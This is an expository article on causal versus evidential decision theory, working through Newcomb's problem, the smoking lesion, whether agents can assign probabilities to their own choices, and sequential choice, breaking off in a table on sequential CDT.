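# Causal decision theory for agents who predict their own future choices

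## What are causal and evidential expected utility?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its acts will lead to. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by the results the agent expects them to cause. Its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), ranks them by how much the agent would welcome the news that it had performed them. The two rankings agree in most everyday choices but differ when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. Philosophers have argued over such cases since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb had invented. Choosing is more complicated for an agent that can predict what it is about to do, or that expects to face the same choice again tomorrow, because it is then also uncertain about its own conduct.

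### Acts, states and dependency hypotheses

The acts in a decision problem are the options the agent can take at will. The states are the ways the world might be, described so that exactly one of them is true. An act and a state together fix an outcome, and the outcome's utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants it. Probabilities here are degrees of belief, so an agent whose probability for rain is 0.8 is 80% confident of rain. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

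That leaves open which states to use, and a bad choice of states leads to bad advice. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing has a utility of 5 for her if she hasn't studied and 1 if she has, while failing has a utility of −2 if she hasn't studied and −8 if she has. Studying raises her chance of passing from 0.2 to 0.9, so studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. She should therefore study. Using passing and failing as the states would suggest that she shouldn't, because not studying has the higher utility in each state, but this ignores that studying makes her more likely to pass.

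David Lewis avoided the mistake by building causation into the states, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. His states are dependency hypotheses, each a full statement of how the things the agent cares about depend, and do not depend, on what the agent does. Three matter for the student: she would pass whether or not she studied, she would pass only if she studied, or she would fail either way. She can't control which of these is true. Her act only determines which outcome she gets, given the true hypothesis. If she gives the three hypotheses probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the expected utility is again 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying, but this time the probabilities are the same for both acts.

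Write K for a dependency hypothesis, A for an act, and u(A, K) for the utility of doing A when K is true. P(K) is the agent's probability for K. P(K | A), the probability of K given A, is the probability that K and A are both true divided by the probability of A. The two kinds of expected utility are then:

V(A) = Σ_K P(K | A) × u(A, K)

U(A) = Σ_K P(K) × u(A, K)

Σ_K denotes the sum over all dependency hypotheses. V is evidential utility, which EDT maximises, and U is causal utility, which CDT maximises. The letters come from *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978), where V stands for an act's value as news and U for how effectively it gets the agent what it wants.

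The two formulas use the same utilities but different probabilities. V uses the beliefs about K that the agent would have on learning that it had done A, while U uses the same beliefs about K for every act. For the student, V and U are equal as long as her decision to study is no evidence about which of the three hypotheses is true. They would differ if studying were also a sign of being a good student, who would pass anyway.

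### The smoking lesion

Philosophers usually show the difference with a story about smoking. In reality smoking causes lung cancer. The story supposes that it does not, and that a lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer, so that smokers get cancer more often although smoking is harmless. Among people who have the lesion, smokers are no more likely than others to get cancer, and the same is true among people who lack it. In the version that Egan (2005), in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, gives, a woman called Susan knows all this. She would rather smoke than not if she is going to get cancer, and she would rather smoke than not if she isn't. Should she smoke? (The tobacco companies of the 1950s promoted a hypothesis of much this kind, with a gene in place of the lesion.)

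Suppose smoking is worth 10 to Susan and cancer −100, and she gets cancer exactly when she has the lesion. The two dependency hypotheses are that she has the lesion and gets cancer whether or not she smokes, and that she lacks it and stays healthy either way.

| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −90 | 10 |
| Abstain | −100 | 0 |

Suppose that her probability for having the lesion is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she abstains. Then:

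V(smoke) = 0.8 × (−90) + 0.2 × 10 = −70

V(abstain) = 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 0 = −20

Abstaining has the higher evidential utility by 50. For causal utility, call her probability for the lesion p, whatever it may be:

U(smoke) = p × (−90) + (1 − p) × 10 = 10 − 100p

U(abstain) = p × (−100) + (1 − p) × 0 = −100p

Smoking comes out ahead by 10, and p has dropped out. Susan does not even need to know how likely the lesion is.

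Smoking adds 10 points in either calculation. In V it also subtracts 100 times the difference between 0.8 and 0.2, or 60 points, purely because of what smoking would indicate, so V is 50 points lower if Susan smokes. If the two conditional probabilities were less than 0.1 apart, an agent who maximised V would smoke too. Several defenders of EDT say that the probabilities would be equal in any realistic case, because Susan's craving already gives her any evidence that her smoking could (the "tickle defence").

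Cancer lowers the U of smoking if there is a real chance that smoking causes it. Robert Stalnaker's *Letter to David Lewis* (1980), written in 1972, describes a man who thinks it equally likely that smoking causes cancer in some people and that a genetic disposition causes both smoking and cancer. In the terms used here, he has a further dependency hypothesis to consider, that he would get cancer if he smoked and not otherwise. If that hypothesis has probability q and his utilities are the same as Susan's, the U of smoking exceeds that of abstaining by 10 − 100q, so he should smoke only if q is below 0.1. The rest of the correlation between smoking and cancer, however strong, does not affect the causal ranking.

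### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The dominance argument for taking both boxes is that the agent can't now change what is in them, and together they hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, whatever the predictor did. The argument for taking one box is based on expected returns. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) assumes the predictor is right 99% of the time, so the expected return is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for one box and 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000 for both. If utility is measured in dollars, these figures are the values of V, while U is 1,000 higher for taking both boxes,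 whatever probability the agent gives to the million being there.

Nozick reported that nearly everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they split almost evenly over what it was. A 2020 survey of professional philosophers, cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, still found them divided, with 39.0% taking both boxes and 31.2% taking one.

The issue can also arise without such a predictor. Suppose two prisoners, held apart, must each confess or stay silent. If both confess, they serve 5 years each, and if both stay silent, they serve 1. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves 8. They think in much the same way, and each is 80% confident that the other will make the same choice he does. Counting each year as −1, V is −4 for confessing and −2.4 for silence. But one prisoner's choice has no effect on the other's, even though it is good evidence of it,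 so U is higher for confessing, which saves 3 years if the other confesses and 1 year if he stays silent.

### The case for each theory

The basic case for CDT is that a choice should aim at good results, not at signs of them. If an act is evidence of a happy state but does not help cause it, "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" to do it, as Stalnaker put it. In *Causal decision theory* (1988, first published in 1981), Lewis charges EDT with "an irrational policy of managing the news". By abstaining, Susan would give up a pleasure to avoid evidence of a lesion she already has or lacks.

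Gallow gives a sharper version of the complaint in *Escaping the Cycle*. In a small Newcomb problem, the player may take one of two boxes, L or M. If the predictor expected L, there is $100 in L and $110 in M. If the predictor expected M, L is empty and M holds $10. The predictor is right 90% of the time, so V is 90 for L and 20 for M, although M always holds $10 more. The player is playing for a poor orphan, Oliver, who can see into the boxes and asks for M whatever he sees. A player who maximises V still takes L. The show's producers then offer to let Oliver say exactly what he sees, and threaten to take $60 from him if the player refuses to listen. Listening would lead the player to take M, worth 20, while refusing and taking L is worth 90 − 60 = 30. So a player who cares only about Oliver's welfare lets him lose $60 to avoid hearing something true and relevant.

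That result is awkward for EDT, but an evidentialist can point out that players in this game who refuse to listen and take L leave Oliver with more on average. The best-known argument for EDT rests on the same observation about Newcomb's problem: people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, while those who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. If the aim is money, the evidentialist argues, there is no better measure of a choice than how much money it tends to be followed by.

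Causal decision theorists answer that the people who took both boxes could never have got the million. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives an analogy with two buttons marked "dark" and "blonde". A blonde person who presses "blonde" gets a million, and a dark-haired person who presses "dark" gets a thousand. Nearly everyone who presses "blonde" gets rich, but it would still be silly for a dark-haired person to press it. The analogy works if an agent's disposition to take both boxes is as fixed at the moment of choice as their hair colour. Someone who thinks that taking one box is simply up to the agent will not find it convincing, and the argument has more or less stalled on this disagreement.

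Two further arguments for EDT do not depend on how much anyone wins. First, EDT does not need the concept of causation, which some philosophers have thought too obscure to build a theory of rationality on. Second, on a standard account of desire, V(A) just is how desirable the agent finds the proposition that it does A, so a causal decision theorist has to allow that a rational agent may choose an act it finds less desirable than another available act. There are also attempts to show that CDT fails by its own standards. *Causal Decision Theory is false* describes a case in which an agent who follows CDT takes a bet she is certain to lose when she could have taken one she was certain to win.

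### Who holds which view

The early causal theorists wrote the formula for U in different ways. Stalnaker proposed in his letter that outcomes be weighted by the probability of a counterfactual, "if I were to do A, then O would happen", and Gibbard and Harper developed the proposal. It gives bad results when there is no fact about what would have happened. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow gives the example of paying $100 for a bet that returns $1 if you win a coin toss. If it is not determinate how the coin would have landed, then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" both have probability zero, and taking the bet comes out as good as declining it. Lewis and Brian Skyrms avoided this problem by using states that settle the chances of the outcomes rather than the outcomes themselves. James Joyce, in his 1999 book, allowed that even the chances might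 not be determinate. Gallow proves that on certain assumptions all these versions give the same values for U, so the formula with dependency hypotheses can represent them here.

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) is the classic statement of EDT. Jeffrey later required choices to be ratifiable, meaning that an act should still look best once the agent is sure of choosing it. Ellery Eells defended EDT by arguing that it recommends the same choices as CDT, including taking both boxes, for an agent who knows its own beliefs and desires. Arif Ahmed defends EDT as a real alternative and has raised several of the main objections to CDT. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, CDT is the more widely held view among those who distinguish the two.

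### When the agent's own choices are uncertain

U does not use probabilities conditional on the act, but it does use P(K), which can depend on what the agent expects to do. For example, if Susan gives probability s to her smoking, her probability for the lesion is 0.8s + 0.2(1 − s), or 0.2 + 0.6s. As she goes from being sure she will abstain to being sure she will smoke, U(smoke) falls from −10 to −70 and U(abstain) from −20 to −80. The difference stays at 10 because the lesion does the same harm whichever she does. In other problems the difference changes. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, points out that causal theorists often talk as if information about one's own likely acts were irrelevant to a decision, though it is irrelevant only if it does not bear on how the acts compare as causes. Later choices raise a related difficulty,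 since the effects of an act today may depend on what the same agent does tomorrow, which today the agent can only predict. Some of the uncertain facts that affect U are then the agent's own choices.

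## Can an agent assign probabilities to its own choices?

Susan's probability for the lesion depended on s, her probability that she would smoke. Some philosophers deny that she can assign a value to s while she is still deciding. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, proposed that decision models should not include probabilities for acts under the agent's control. Isaac Levi defended much the same view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". On this view, other people can assign a 70% probability to Susan smoking, but she can't while she is deciding.

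Many philosophers accept that an agent who is still choosing can't be certain what it will choose. Spohn and Levi also rule out the agent assigning its choices intermediate probabilities, such as 0.7. They allow probabilities conditional on a choice, so Susan can still assign a probability to getting cancer given that she smokes.

### The arguments for the ban

Spohn's first argument is that probabilities for acts have no role in choosing. An agent considers what each act would lead to and how much it would like the results, and picks the act it likes most, "be its probability as it may". An observer can therefore learn nothing about those probabilities from the agent's choices, and has no reason to include them in a model of the beliefs and desires behind those choices.

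The ban also covers some events that are not acts. Susan's probability for the lesion is 0.2 + 0.6s, where s is her probability of smoking, so if her probability for the lesion is 0.5, s must be 0.5. If she can't have a probability for smoking, then she can't have an unconditional one for the lesion either. Spohn accepts this for every event whose probability varies with the act.

His second argument is about betting. Decision theorists often measure people's probabilities by the bets they will accept. If someone will pay at most $7 for a ticket that returns $10 if it rains, her betting rate for rain is 0.7, and this method treats that rate as her probability. The method goes wrong when she controls the event. Suppose a diner values white wine at 10 and red wine at 6, so she would normally order white. Someone offers her a ticket that pays out if she orders red, with the price and payout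 in the same units of utility. Buying the ticket and ordering red is worth 6 plus the net gain on the ticket, so she should do both if the net gain is more than 4.

| Price | Payout | Price ÷ payout | Net gain | Value of buying the ticket and ordering red | Does she buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 0.67 | 5 | 11 | Yes |
| 4 | 6 | 0.67 | 2 | 8 | No |
| 90 | 95 | 0.95 | 5 | 11 | Yes |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 3 | 9 | No |

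The prices and payouts in the top two rows come from Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002). The ratio of price to payout is the same in both, yet she buys one ticket and declines the other. Her decisions depend only on the net gain, because the ticket itself gives her a reason to order red. The usual method would nonetheless take her purchase at 90 to show that she is at least about 95% sure of ordering red, and her refusal at 1 to show that she is at most 25% sure.

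*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) restates Levi's main argument, which uses a bet on the act the agent prefers. Suppose the diner prefers white wine and is offered a ticket that pays out if she orders it. She now has four options, since she can order red or white, with or without the ticket. At any price up to the full payout, no option is better than buying the ticket and ordering white, so her betting rate for white is 1. If her probability equals her betting rate, she is certain that she will order white. But Levi holds that an act is available to an agent only if the agent regards it as a serious possibility, so red was never available to her. By the same reasoning, no agent has an inferior option, and the rule that one should choose the best option never excludes anything. To avoid that result, Levi gives up the assumption that the diner has a probability for her choice.

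Levi allows that an agent might have probabilities for its own choices, but he says they would be a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, and the agent could not use them to calculate expected utilities.

### The replies

Both betting arguments assume that a probability is a betting rate, and Rabinowicz, Joyce and Hájek all reject this. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek imagines a bet that pays him a million dollars if he falls asleep tonight. He is very confident that he will fall asleep, as he does every night, but with that much money at stake he would lie awake in a panic. The bet would change his probability of falling asleep, so it could not measure the probability he has now.

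Rabinowicz agrees that people have no betting rates for the acts they are deliberating about, and concludes that betting rates are an imperfect measure of belief. He also describes a way to measure such beliefs in principle. The agent commits to a bet on its own act at a fixed price, with no idea whether the other party will make it buy or sell the bet, so the commitment gives it no new reason to perform the act or avoid it. Suppose the diner's probability for ordering red is 0.3 and the bet pays 10 if she does. At a price of 3, buying and selling both have an expected value of 0. At 4 she would lose 1 on average as a buyer, and at 2 she would lose 1 on average as a seller. If she judges the commitment by whichever role is worse for her, she will accept only a price of 3, which reveals her probability. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so completely ignorant of what the other party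 will ask.

More specifically, he objects to Levi that the diner's willingness to buy the ticket and order white does not show that she would buy the ticket considered on its own. Similarly, a driver behind a slow vehicle may be ready to swerve and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he is unsure whether he will swerve. Levi replies that anyone with such doubts does not fully control the combined act, so it is not one of their options. That seems a fair answer to the driver example. But Levi also says that his argument depends on equating probabilities with betting rates, and he gives a critic no independent reason to equate them.

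Hájek also attacks the parts of Levi's argument that don't involve bets. An agent can doubt its own rationality and so give an inferior act some probability. Even if it is certain that it will choose rationally, it may not yet know which act is best, which is presumably why it is deliberating. An agent can also be sure that it won't do something and still be able to do it. The diner may be certain that she will order white, but the waiter would still bring her red if she asked.

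The remaining argument, which Levi and Spohn share, is that these probabilities have no use. Rabinowicz answers that an agent may have had good evidence yesterday about what it would do today, and starting to deliberate does not undermine that evidence. The probabilities can also save effort, since an agent has little reason to think hard about an unattractive act that it is very unlikely to choose.

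Joyce concedes part of Spohn's point. *Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price 2019) quotes a 2002 reply to Levi in which Joyce says it is always a mistake to conclude that one should do something from how likely one is to do it. But he also holds that agents must be able to form beliefs about their own acts as they deliberate if they are to count as free agents. Levi complains that CDT requires self-prediction, and Joyce replies that nothing in the theory forces agents to predict their acts. The formula for U contains no P(A), but it does contain P(K), and in a case like Susan's, P(K) and the conditional probabilities together fix P(A). Hájek therefore argues that an agent without probabilities for its options would sometimes have no causal utilities either. Susan could manage without them, because smoking comes out ahead by 10 whatever her probability for the lesion, but an agent whose ranking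 depended on P(K) could not. I think Hájek's argument is the best answer to Spohn's first argument, at least for anyone who accepts CDT.

Hájek adds that the ban would make probabilities vanish when deliberation starts and reappear when it ends, although the agent has learned nothing that would justify either change. Liu and Price think such gaps are harmless. Suppose Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, and is now thinking over new evidence. It would be misleading to report her confidence as 75%, and she has not yet arrived at another figure.

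Their own defence of the ban is that "What am I going to do now?" is, for the person deciding, a question about what to do. They imagine a bed and breakfast host who asks a guest whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. The first question calls for a decision and the second for a prediction. If the second question were also about today, it would only repeat the first. This version of the ban is fairly modest, because it stops an agent from forecasting its current choice from evidence but allows a probability that comes from earlier, tentative deliberation. It is therefore compatible with the models discussed later, in which an agent revises its self-prediction as it compares its options.

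### Present and later choices

An agent planning a sequence of choices has to predict the later ones. In a game that Rabinowicz describes, X can stop, which gives both players 9, or pass the move to Y. Y can then stop, which gives both players 0, or pass the move back to X, who chooses between 0 and 10 for both. Suppose X is sure that Y would pass the move back. If X assigns probability r to choosing 10 at the end, passing has an expected value of 10r, so X needs a value for r to compare passing with stopping, and should pass only if r is above 0.9.

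In a 1991 paper that Rabinowicz quotes, Levi says that an agent at stage 1 may well have probabilities for what it will choose at stage 2, given each option it has now. The stage 2 options are not yet available to it, and it can regard its later choices much as it regards other people's.

Spohn's position is less settled. In 1977 he discussed the remark that he was very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. He took it to be about his circumstances, for example that the weather was unlikely to be warm enough or that nobody was likely to offer him 1,000 marks to wear them. He added that such remarks are out of place once he has to decide. Rabinowicz reports that in a 1978 book Spohn seemed to consider banning probabilities for future acts, but that by 1999 he allowed them and excluded only probabilities for present acts. In *The no probabilities for acts-principle*, Ledwig (2005) also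 argues that the principle is best understood as covering only acts the agent can perform now. Unlike others who limit self-prediction, Frederic Schick denies that agents can be certain even of choices they expect to make later, because they can already agonise over them.

The main defenders of the ban allow sequential planning, but the ban still creates a problem for an agent who expects to face the same choice again. Hájek imagines choosing between pizza and Chinese food tonight while believing that he will make the same choice next Tuesday. His probability for pizza next Tuesday must then equal his probability for pizza tonight, so if he can't have a probability for tonight's choice, he can't have one for next Tuesday's either. He can still have a probability for next Tuesday's choice given tonight's, which is all that EDT needs. It is also enough for CDT if tonight's choice would cause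 next Tuesday's. If tonight's choice is only a sign of next Tuesday's, CDT treats next Tuesday's choice as part of the dependency hypothesis and needs an unconditional probability for it.

### Are free acts independent of the past?

The philosopher Frank Ramsey, whom Hájek quotes, wrote that any present volition of ours "is (for us) irrelevant to any past event", although other people can treat it as a sign of the past. This claim is separate from the ban on probabilities for acts, and it matters more for EDT. Susan could be 70% sure that she will smoke and still regard smoking as no evidence about the lesion. She could also have no probability for smoking and still think the lesion more likely given that she smokes.

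If Ramsey's claim is right and the relevant dependency hypotheses concern only the past, P(K | A) equals P(K) and V equals U. EDT then agrees with CDT that Susan should smoke and that an agent in Newcomb's problem should take both boxes. One choice would also give much less evidence about another. If only a long-standing character trait links today's choice to tomorrow's, and today's choice is no evidence of the trait, then it is no evidence of tomorrow's choice either.

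Ahmed examines the case for this independence in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* and rejects it. Schwarz's *A dutch book against CDT?* sets out the best argument Ahmed finds for it. According to this argument, when someone is deliberating, the question of what they will do is the same as the question of what they should do. For example, a gambling addict's record of giving in is evidence that she will gamble again but not a reason to gamble, so it should not affect her answer. Ahmed responds that "I will gamble" can express either a prediction or an intention, so her record may be relevant to her prediction even if it is irrelevant to her intention.

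Schwarz is unsure about that distinction but thinks the argument fails anyway. When the addict starts to deliberate, her beliefs about what she will do reflect her record, and what she will do is plainly a different question from what she should do. The difference shrinks as she settles on an act, but someone who doubts her own rationality can still expect to do one thing while believing she ought to do another. He also points out that decision theory is concerned with whether a hypothesis about the past is evidence about the act. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem has no idea what the predictor forecast. The hypothesis that it forecast one box makes it likely that the agent will take one box, but gives the agent no reason to do so.

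In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed blames what he sees as CDT's failures in sequences of choices on the idea that evidential links visible to observers are invisible or irrelevant to the agent. CDT requires only that these links be irrelevant to comparing acts. Susan can admit that her smoking would be evidence of the lesion and still rank her options by U.

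## How should a causal decision maker count its later choices?

An agent who follows CDT should take Levi's suggestion and treat its later choices much like other people's, as uncertain facts that it may be able to influence but can't decide now. The reason, given in Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* (2021), is that an agent directly controls only what it does at the present choice point.

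A later choice that today's act can't affect is part of the dependency hypothesis, as in Hájek's pizza example. If today's act can affect the later choice, the hypothesis specifies what the agent would choose tomorrow after each act open to it today.

### Links between today's choice and tomorrow's

One choice can cause another. A cigarette today may strengthen a habit, or a person may respond tomorrow to what they did today. Two choices can also have a common cause without affecting each other, as when an impulsive temperament makes someone likely to smoke on both days. Sometimes there is no link, so today's choice is no evidence about tomorrow's.

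Under CDT, a later choice counts only insofar as today's act affects it, while under EDT a correlation due to a common cause counts too. Statistics alone rarely show which kind of link is present. People who smoke on Monday mostly smoke on Tuesday too, but this could be because Monday's smoking strengthens the habit or because the same temperament leads them to smoke on both days. A causal agent therefore needs a belief about how today's act affects tomorrow's, as well as a record of how often the two occur together.

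### Smoking on two days

Suppose Ben can smoke one cigarette today and one tomorrow, and each gives him pleasure worth 3. Smoking is harmful this time, and the harm depends on how many he smokes in total. The table shows his pleasure minus the harm for three patterns of harm.

| Harm from 0, 1 and 2 cigarettes | Smokes neither | Smokes one | Smokes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
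| 0, 5, 7 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| 0, 1, 7 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

Let q be Ben's probability that he will smoke tomorrow, and suppose that nothing he does today affects tomorrow's choice. If each cigarette does 2 units of harm, as in the top row, U is 1 + q for smoking today and q for abstaining. Smoking today is better by 1 whatever q is, so Ben doesn't need to predict tomorrow's choice.

With harms of 0, 5 and 7, he does need to:

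U(smoke today) = q × (−1) + (1 − q) × (−2) = q − 2

U(abstain today) = q × (−2) + (1 − q) × 0 = −2q

Smoking today is better exactly when q is above 2/3. One cigarette does harm of 5, and a second adds only 2. Today's cigarette gives Ben pleasure of 3, and it adds harm of 2 if he is going to smoke tomorrow anyway or 5 if he isn't.

With harms of 0, 1 and 7, the advice reverses. U is 2 − 3q for smoking today and 2q for abstaining, so smoking is better exactly when q is below 0.4. The first cigarette adds harm of only 1 and the second adds 6, so Ben should smoke today only if he is fairly confident that he won't smoke tomorrow.

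Now take the harms of 0, 5 and 7 again, and suppose that Ben's temperament tends to make him choose the same way on both days. His probability for smoking tomorrow is 0.9 given that he smokes today and 0.1 given that he abstains, although neither choice affects the other. Then:

V(smoke today) = 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−2) = −1.1

V(abstain today) = 0.1 × (−2) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.2

EDT tells him to abstain. What CDT tells him depends on what he expects to do today. If he is sure that he will smoke, q is 0.9, and U is −1.1 for smoking and −1.8 for abstaining. If he is sure that he will abstain, q is 0.1, and U is −1.9 for smoking and −0.2 for abstaining. So he should smoke if he expects to smoke and abstain if he expects to abstain, with the change coming where his probability for smoking today is about 0.71. (Single choices can show the same feedback between forecast and advice.)

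If the figures of 0.9 and 0.1 came from habit instead, smoking today would itself raise the chance of smoking tomorrow. U would then equal V, and Ben should abstain no matter what he expected to do.

Defenders of the two theories can argue over the common-cause version much as they do over Newcomb's problem, but the causal agent is in a better position here. CDT always recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, whereas Ben can follow CDT and still abstain if he expects to.

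### When tomorrow's self can see today's act

So far Ben has based his forecast on his temperament. Suppose instead that tomorrow he will remember what he did today and choose whatever gives him the best total. He can predict that choice by backward induction, solving the last choice first and reasoning back to the present.

If smoking zero, one or two cigarettes causes harms of 0, 5 and 7 respectively, then smoking today will lead him to smoke tomorrow, because a second cigarette would raise his total from −2 to −1. If he abstains today, he will abstain tomorrow too, because a cigarette then would lower his total from 0 to −2. His total is −1 if he smokes today and 0 if he abstains, so according to CDT he should abstain. His forecast of today's choice no longer matters, because today's act now determines tomorrow's.

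This result holds even if Ben thinks he will probably choose wrongly tomorrow. If he thinks he will do so with probability e, whatever he does today, then U is −1 − e for smoking and −2e for abstaining. Abstaining is therefore better unless he is certain that he will choose wrongly.

With harms of 0, 1 and 7, backward induction leaves him indifferent. If he smokes today he will abstain tomorrow, and if he abstains today he will smoke tomorrow, so he ends up with 2 either way.

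The calculation does assume that tomorrow's self knows what today's self did. An agent who can't recall its earlier acts faces a different problem.

### Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choice

Philosophers and economists distinguish several ways of dealing with one's later selves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains them with the story of Ulysses, who must sail past the sirens' island. He would most like to sail unrestrained, hear them sing and go home, but he knows that once he hears the song he will want to stay on the island forever. He can instead have his crew tie him to the mast, which would be somewhat humiliating but would get him home.

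A myopic or "naive" chooser assumes that every path through the sequence is open and sets off on the one that looks best now. A naive Ulysses would sail unrestrained and never get home. A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will do later and picks the best present act given that prediction. If getting home freely is worth 10 to Ulysses, getting home tied up is worth 8 and staying on the island is worth 0, he should have himself tied to the mast whenever his probability of staying if unrestrained is above 0.2, and in the story that probability is 1.

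A resolute chooser adopts the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if another act looks better when the time comes. The economist Robert Strotz developed the idea of sophisticated choice, and the philosopher Edward McClennen is the best-known defender of resolute choice. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* treats how choices at different times should fit together as a separate question from the one that divides CDT and EDT, but argues that the answers constrain each other.

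In practice, the causal rule for later choices amounts to sophisticated choice. Suppose Ben, with harms of 0, 5 and 7, knows that a craving will make him smoke tomorrow whatever he does today. If he is myopic, he abstains today as the first step towards abstaining on both days, but smokes tomorrow and gets −2. If he is sophisticated, he smokes today as well and gets −1. A resolute Ben would abstain on both days and get 0.

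This argument for being resolute conflicts with the case as described, in which Ben smokes tomorrow whatever he does today. If making a resolution would stop him, then making one is an act open to him today, and a sophisticated Ben would make it too.

A harder case for the sophisticated chooser is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting damage. The money will be in your account before it is time to drink, and you can keep it whether or not you drink. You may not use hypnosis or arrange an outside penalty for not drinking.

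Most people would gladly accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon, drinking the toxin can't earn you anything. A sophisticated chooser therefore predicts that it won't drink, which makes it hard to intend to.

McClennen and David Gauthier conclude that you should adopt the plan to drink and then carry it out. They hold that being rational means deliberating in the way that serves you best overall, and someone who sticks to such plans gets the million. Many philosophers find it absurd that drinking the toxin could be rational once the money is in the bank. *Decision Theory* raises the more general problem that choosing against one's preferences at the time seems to conflict with the notion of preference. If an agent cares about keeping its resolutions, the values it assigns to outcomes should already reflect that. Ben, for example, could value an outcome less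 if it involves breaking his word to himself, and a sophisticated calculation would then include this.

The toxin puzzle shows that a causal agent can lose money by being predictable, but drinking the toxin still clearly has a lower U tomorrow afternoon than not drinking it.

People may be more resolute than the sophisticated model suggests. Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated*, studied how people make decisions in sequence and found that the majority were resolute, a significant minority were sophisticated, and few were naive or myopic, which they count as separate types. These findings describe how people behave, not how they should, but they are useful to a sophisticated chooser because a good forecast of your later choices will take into account whether you tend to stick to plans.

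### Choosing a plan and choosing an act

Comparing whole plans lets an agent avoid forecasting only if the agent can settle all its choices now. Ben could list the four ways of combining today's choice with tomorrow's, see that abstaining on both days gives the highest total, 0, and begin by abstaining. But if he can't settle tomorrow's choice now, and is confident that he will smoke tomorrow, he can't get that total by abstaining today.

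In Schwarz's case Middle Knowledge, the two ways of choosing differ even though the agent is sure of following the best plan. There are two doors. Behind the left door is a transparent box containing $7. Behind the right door are two opaque boxes, one black and one white, and you must take exactly one of them if you go in. A psychologist has worked out which opaque box you would take, and has put $10 in it and nothing in the other.

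Suppose you are sure that you will go left, and you think it equally likely that you would take the black box or the white one if you went right. The plan of going left is worth $7. The plan of going right and taking a particular box, black or white, is worth 0.5 × $10 = $5, so going left is the best plan. But the act of going right is worth $10, because the money is in whichever box you would take. You should therefore go right, even though you can't say in advance which box you will choose.

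The plans look worse because each one fixes the box in advance, which leaves open whether the psychologist expected that box. When you evaluate the act, you let your later self choose as it would, and the money is in whichever box it would choose.

Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* proves that this sort of conflict can't arise if the agent is rational, has stable basic desires, and learns nothing relevant between its choices. The agent must also be able to tell what it would choose later after each act it could perform now, and be sure that it would carry on with the plan if it took the plan's next step. Under these conditions, if a plan has the highest U once the agent is sure of following it, each act in the plan also has the highest U when the agent comes to choose it. An agent who knows that its later self will be rational can often work out what that self would choose, except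 when two later options would both be acceptable, as the black and white boxes are.

### Sequential versions of CDT and EDT

In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) extend both theories to an agent that alternates between acting and observing over a fixed lifetime. They find one natural way to extend CDT and two ways to extend EDT.

In this model, a hidden state that the agent can't observe directly, such as a parasitic infection, may influence both what the agent does and what happens to it. Each act and observation can influence everything that comes later. A policy is a rule that fixes one act for every possible history of acts and observations. The agent evaluates a policy by adding up the expected utility of its observations at each step. The theories differ in the probabilities they use for the next observation.

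An evidential agent can condition on its next act alone or on its whole future policy. Everitt and colleagues describe these as evidence from "what I do next" and evidence from "the kind of agent I am". Both seem reasonable readings of evidential decision theory, and they can lead to different choices.

The causal agent evaluates an act by supposing that an intervention sets it. This cuts the act off from its own causes, so the act carries no information about the hidden state. The agent could suppose an intervention on that act alone or on its whole future policy. Everitt and colleagues prove that the probability of the next observation is the same either way, so these two candidate versions of sequential CDT are equivalent. The later interventions make no difference because they also carry no information about the hidden state, and later acts can't cause earlier observations.

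Two of their examples show how the versions behave. In the first, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also causes unpleasant symptoms. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it if present, and may later meet a kitten it would enjoy petting. In the second, an agent who will face Newcomb's problem can pay $300,000, before the predictor makes its forecast, to sign a contract that makes it pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes.

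| Version | What it treats as evidence about the hidden state | Parasite problem | Newcomb's problem with a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Past acts and observations | Sees the doctor, pets the kitten | Signs, takes one box |
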